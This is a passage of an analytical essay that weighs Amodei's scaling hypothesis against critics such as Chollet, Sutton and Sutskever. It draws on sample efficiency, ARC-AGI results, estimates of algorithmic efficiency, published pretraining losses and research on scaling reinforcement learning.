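Amodei concedes a large gap between models and humans in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million by age eighteen. Models are trained on trillions of word pieces, and even one trillion is more than 5,000 times the child's total. Amodei explains the gap by placing pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution. A brain starts with regions already wired to its inputs and outputs, while a language model starts as random numbers, so pretraining has to make up for the missing evolution.

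The analogy holds only in part. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed on anything close to the information in trillions of words. Most of what it passes on must be a good way of learning, which Sutton thinks the models lack.

Where data is plentiful, inefficient learning mainly costs money, and a developer pays once for a model that it can copy millions of times. Sutton himself told Patel that every child has to start again, while a digital mind could learn something once and hand it on. The gap matters more to the forecast where data is scarce or doesn't exist in advance. Patel's example is a video editor who spends six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is supposed to do any remote job, so it has to be able to do this one.

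Amodei answered that a trained model learns quickly from its context, the text in front of it. He estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million word pieces. At 250 words a minute, it takes about 50 hours, a little more than a working week. Six months of full-time reading would need a context of roughly 20 million. Patel pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed roughly there, and that people report worse results with very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem, since developers have to train on longer contexts and find the memory to store them. He also saw a good chance that within a year or two developers would solve continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job.

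Amodei's strongest example is programming, because a model can read a company's code and take in much of what a new engineer would need months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of the work. The gap in on-the-job learning therefore probably matters little to a forecast about software, but it remains a serious objection to a forecast about all remote work.

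### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet made sample efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. In a much simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

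If two systems play a game equally well, but one practiced for 100 games and the other for ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A developer with unlimited data can raise a system's skill on any single task by giving it more experience, without necessarily improving the ratio of skill to experience. OpenAI's Dota program, one of the systems in which Amodei saw his pattern, had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game. To Amodei, it showed that scaling also works in games, but by Chollet's definition most of the program's skill came from the amount of practice rather than from intelligence.

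Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background, and some of them form closed loops. The rule is to turn the black cells inside the loops yellow and leave everything else unchanged. A person sees this after two or three examples. It takes no specialist knowledge, only basic notions such as "inside" and "outside", and since every puzzle has a different rule, memorizing old ones is of limited use.

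In 2024 Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. He also said that year that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) uses in its headline. Results on his test seemed to support his argument about language models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved about 5 percent of the puzzles, although models had grown enormously since 2019.

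### How the ARC-AGI scores rose

| Test | Date | System | Score (percent) | Cost, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | About 5 | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7 | $2,680 for 100 puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24 | $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | |
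| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (own notes only) | 7.78 | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (own notes only) | 62.7 | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (reasoning kept) | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100 | |

The first jump came from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 made six attempts at each puzzle in the run listed here. In a second run, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used 172 times the compute, which would cost about $460,000 at the same price. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not, but he did not think pretraining had produced this ability. Models that don't use long chains of reasoning still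 did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

The result is awkward for both Chollet and Amodei. Chollet was right that bigger pretrained models alone would not solve his puzzles. But the models also needed more RL and more compute while answering, which fits Amodei's hypothesis about scalable objectives and raw compute fairly well. Amodei can't claim to have predicted this, however, because his lists don't separately mention compute used while answering.

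ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each one. On ARC-AGI-1, two human testers scored 97 and 98 percent, and the best models now match those scores. Late in 2025, Chollet still wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and plan, and the score depends on how many actions this takes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below half a percent for both models. According to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion with intenex, Chollet warned in February 2026 that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test, and expected models to master it in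 about a year. They did so in about seven months.

The test's setup caused part of the early failure. In the standard setting, a model keeps between moves only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The most dramatic comparison in the press, 7.8 to 99.9 percent, therefore mixes two settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects its own coverage and gives 7.8 to 62.7 percent as the fair comparison, still a gain of about 55 points in two months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from both settings in one column, so GPT-6.2's 100 percent is not evidence of improvement over the 62.7 percent.

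The figures on actions bear most directly on Chollet's argument. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Astra was more expensive than the human testers, however. The foundation paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, and Astra's cheaper run would match that price only if the test had almost 1,500 games, far more than it has.

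Astra's efficiency in Chollet's sense depends on whether its training counts as experience. It learns an unfamiliar game with less experience of that game than a person needs, but its training gave it thousands of times more experience than a person has, possibly including practice on similar games. The human testers also brought decades of experience to the task, so counting only from the first move isn't unfair to them. This is Amodei's distinction between slow training and fast learning in context, and the evidence now supports him in small games with fixed rules.

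Some researchers are still interested in sample efficiency. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, with only the puzzles as data. The model solved 44 percent of a public ARC-AGI-1 set but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers sample efficiency the most important problem in AI and says there is still room to improve it even on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the test.

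Chollet has thus given up the view that systems built on language models can't handle real novelty, but he maintains that scaling pretraining is not enough. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he wants systems that work out a solution to each new problem as a programmer would. ARC Prize, whose report on Astra he reviewed, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but not AGI, because its games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that mastering it would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its position. But since Chollet replaces each beaten test with a harder one, he also needs to say what result would change his mind.

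### Proofs as evidence of novelty

Mathematics is a harder test of whether models only recombine what they have seen. GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI mentions in the same article. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, says that if a network of points and lines stays connected no matter which single line is removed, one can choose a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. No proof existed for the model to memorize, and the same is true of the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in September 2026.

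Such proofs arguably combine known techniques in new ways, as most proofs by mathematicians do. If "recombination" includes solving famous open problems, it is not a limit that would interest a forecaster. The strong form of the claim, that models can only return what people have already worked out, is false.

The proofs provide less evidence about the hard-to-verify tasks that Amodei is unsure of, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Sutton had made a related argument before these results. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such a system has a goal, but said that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. He told Sequoia Capital that in mathematics and Go "we know the model", so the system only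 has to plan with the rules it is given. Amodei had made a similar concession to Patel in 2023, when he said that models learn something about the physical world but not how to move around in it.

### Sutskever's change of mind, and where the critics part

Ilya Sutskever, whose remark about models that "just want to learn" helped convince Amodei, no longer thinks that scale is enough. In November 2025, less than a year before the ARC-AGI-3 results, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. His reason was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably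 have a less impressive career than a student who did well after 100 hours. Sutskever now runs a company that has less compute than OpenAI and is betting on new ideas, so this view suits his business, as the opposite view did in 2017.

Sutskever's diagnosis is close to Chollet's. Sutton's is different, and he and Chollet, the two main critics, would build different systems. Chollet allows a system to start with some basic knowledge of objects, space and number, and asks how far it can get from there with little experience. In his essay, Sutton names space, objects and symmetries as things designers should not build in. He wants systems to keep learning from experience indefinitely and doesn't mind if they need a lot of it.

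Sutton and Chollet would also judge GPT-6 Astra differently. In one setup, it wrote programs that modeled the guards and patrols in a maze game, and another program that checked its predictions against what happened. This looks very much like learning how a world works and then planning in it, something Sutton told Sequoia Capital nobody in the field had achieved. But Astra kept what it learned in notes and code, and its weights did not change. This doesn't matter under Chollet's definition, which considers the skill and how much experience it took to acquire, wherever the system stores the result. For Sutton, it means the model still hasn't learned anything. A system that became as good as a human editor after six months at Patel's editing job would answer Sutton's objection much better than any ARC-AGI score.

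## How much of the progress came from compute, data and better methods

Some of the best evidence against Amodei's claim that clever methods matter little comes from his own company. Jared Kaplan, who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with Amodei and others and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of the growth in models' ability over the past few years.

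Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A model just under that limit used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-3, which works out to growth of about 2.4 times a year over the six and a half years since GPT-3. That is roughly half the rate that Epoch AI estimated for the leading models in 2024. In a note that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that future models would be much bigger. The 2026 models may well be bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though most are also below 10²⁶.

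Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any single training run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because a laboratory needs it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His position is closer to Sutskever's July 2017 view of compute than to Amodei's claim that few methods were missing.

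### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which equals the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result.

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, which is an assumption, and efficiency sixfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold. Logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit, because a scaling law predicts the same proportional drop in loss from every tenfold increase:

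log 24 = log 4 + log 6, or 1.38 = 0.60 + 0.78

Efficiency supplies 0.78 of the 1.38, or 56 percent. If compute grows only 2.4 times a year, the share rises to about two thirds.

The sixfold figure is an estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Comparing models across years is difficult because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. They therefore assumed that every model has one level of ability M and every benchmark one level of difficulty D, related by

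score = σ(a(M − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks put all the models on one scale, and Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do.

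Other estimates range widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Ho and others of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The MIRI paper tracks the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of ability, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the paper's copy on the LessWrong forum objects that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute.

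At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have probably yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The essay also disputes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, because it may count some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the connections between them can slow the system down, and engineers then restore the lost speed. Calling that repair an efficiency gain counts the new chips twice. The essay's author acknowledges having no experience training language models.

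| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency's share of progress if compute grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms alone since 2018 | 1.3 times | 16 percent |
| Earlier paper by Ho and others, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 44 percent |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 times | 50 percent |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 56 percent |
| MIRI, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 67 to 75 percent |

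*My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 percent. Even if efficiency improves threefold a year, it accounts for nearly half of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only raw inputs matter. But Amodei might still be right. The low figure in the first row covers only the learning algorithm, so most of the efficiency gain could have come from better data, which is on his list.

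### Better data against better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public data set from the same year. They trained models on combinations of recipe and data set, using up to 10¹⁹ operations for each model. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and differ in the optimizer, the normalization and much else. The 2019 data set had about 9 billion word pieces from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Data sets from 2025 are far larger and draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model.

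Patel and Han could not fairly compare the losses of models trained on different text, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. On a log scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two compute figures gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold, but the experiment leaves out RL, the companies' private data and any method that only helps in large runs.

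Data is also the largest contributor in a rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with nanochat, a recent program for training small models. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 8 from data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from faster code.

Both results support Amodei's hypothesis, but less than they seem to. Data quality was on his list from the start, yet most people would call training a program to pick out the useful pages a clever method. The hypothesis counts the data as an input and leaves out the ingenuity that went into selecting it.

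Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. Their largest runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering would also mean training the large model on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, runs out of memory and slows down severely, and many of the best-known innovations fixed such problems. Experiments with small models can't measure this contribution because small models never reach those limits.

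### What OpenAI's losses show

OpenAI published its own pretraining record on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds a view much like Amodei's. He writes that AI developers use a variety of methods, but these are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next word piece a probability of 40 percent, while GPT-6.2's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47 percent.

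The chart plots losses against dates, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training operations. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements, and computing capacity it had not been able to use, in a few quick steps. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing.

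Anthropic's losses fit this account. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. By November 2026 they had reached 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the best unreleased model. Even counting the unreleased model, the later rate is about 0.031 a year, less than twice the earlier rate. The two companies test on different text, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but a general speedup in pretraining should have made both companies' losses fall faster by a similar amount.

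The break may also be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits its sample is small. Capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

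If gw is right, money and chips were not enough until researchers had fixed OpenAI's pretraining. This is consistent with Amodei's hypothesis, in which the only role of methods is to remove obstacles. But an obstacle that delays one of the richest laboratories for two years is significant.

### Reinforcement learning

Mowshowitz also points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Kaplan uses the same data to show that loss is a poor measure of a finished model:

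| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

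A study of models with downloadable weights suggests how large this effect is in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that reasoning models still improve at a fixed pretraining loss, at about half the rate of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

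The timing of recent progress also suggests that better methods mattered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to RL and reasoning models. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted large-scale RL later. On this reading, a change of training method nearly doubled each company's rate of progress, though Amodei can answer that RL is one of the objectives he listed.

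His hypothesis also implies that RL should keep improving with more compute. On the logarithmic trend he described to Patel, each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise designed the RL stage of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. Such a climb must end on any test with a maximum score of 100 percent. "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (Khatri and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, fits S-shaped curves instead. The middle of an S-curve looks straight, so both descriptions can fit the results over the range a company has tried.

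Khatri and colleagues' findings only partly support Amodei's hypothesis. With a stable training recipe, they could predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages, which is the kind of regularity he expects. But some recipes leveled off at lower performance than others, and a developer using one of those needs a better method, because more compute won't raise the recipe's ceiling.

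Cost is another limit. In "How Well Does RL Scale?" (2025), Ord reads OpenAI's charts for o1 as showing that a hundredfold increase in RL training improves performance about as much as letting the model use ten times as much compute while answering. Companies could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training, but not once it costs about as much as pretraining.

### What would count against the hypothesis

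Nearly all of these results are compatible with Amodei's hypothesis. Better data and a scalable objective are on his list, and he counts the transformer as removing a blockage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that ideas like the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. But if every method that works can be reclassified as a fix, no finding can count against the hypothesis.

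Measurements at different scales should, however, help distinguish methods that remove an obstacle to scaling from those that only save work. Removing an obstacle should help more as compute grows, while a shortcut that halves the work should do so in small and large runs alike. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the first case with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The design might save 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

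The older evidence favors Amodei, because the methods that mattered most were those that let developers benefit more from added compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The benefit of a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text also grows with scale. Five other well-known refinements together gave a gain of less than 1.5 times.

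Recent gains may be different, and Davidson describes how a company could check. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the better model. The 2026 methods then look 3.3 times as efficient. To find the gain that doesn't depend on the extra compute, the company could then train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times. Anthropic could publish this comparison for its own models. Davidson also made up these figures, but he guesses that companies measure progress every few months, in which case growing compute inflates their estimates only slightly. If so, and if better data doesn't account for the rest, much of the recent progress is the kind of cleverness that Amodei says matters little.

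If inputs decide the outcome, the company with the most compute should usually lead. OpenAI says it has more capacity than Anthropic, but on Anthropic's index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 176.4. The gap is too small to prove much, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup but OpenAI's in their public one. A lasting lead by a company with a hundredth of the compute would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

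The clearest refutation of the hypothesis would be an ability that does not improve while its inputs keep growing. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the judgment separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data, and that improving it could take a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. For a fair test, Amodei would have to say beforehand which obstacle he thinks is limiting progress. If developers removed that obstacle and judgment still did not improve over, say, a hundredfold increase in effective compute, he could not use it to explain the failure.

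Anthropic doesn't expect this, and its early evidence suggests otherwise. The company selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's choice to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake, so the figures show that the models' judgment is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.
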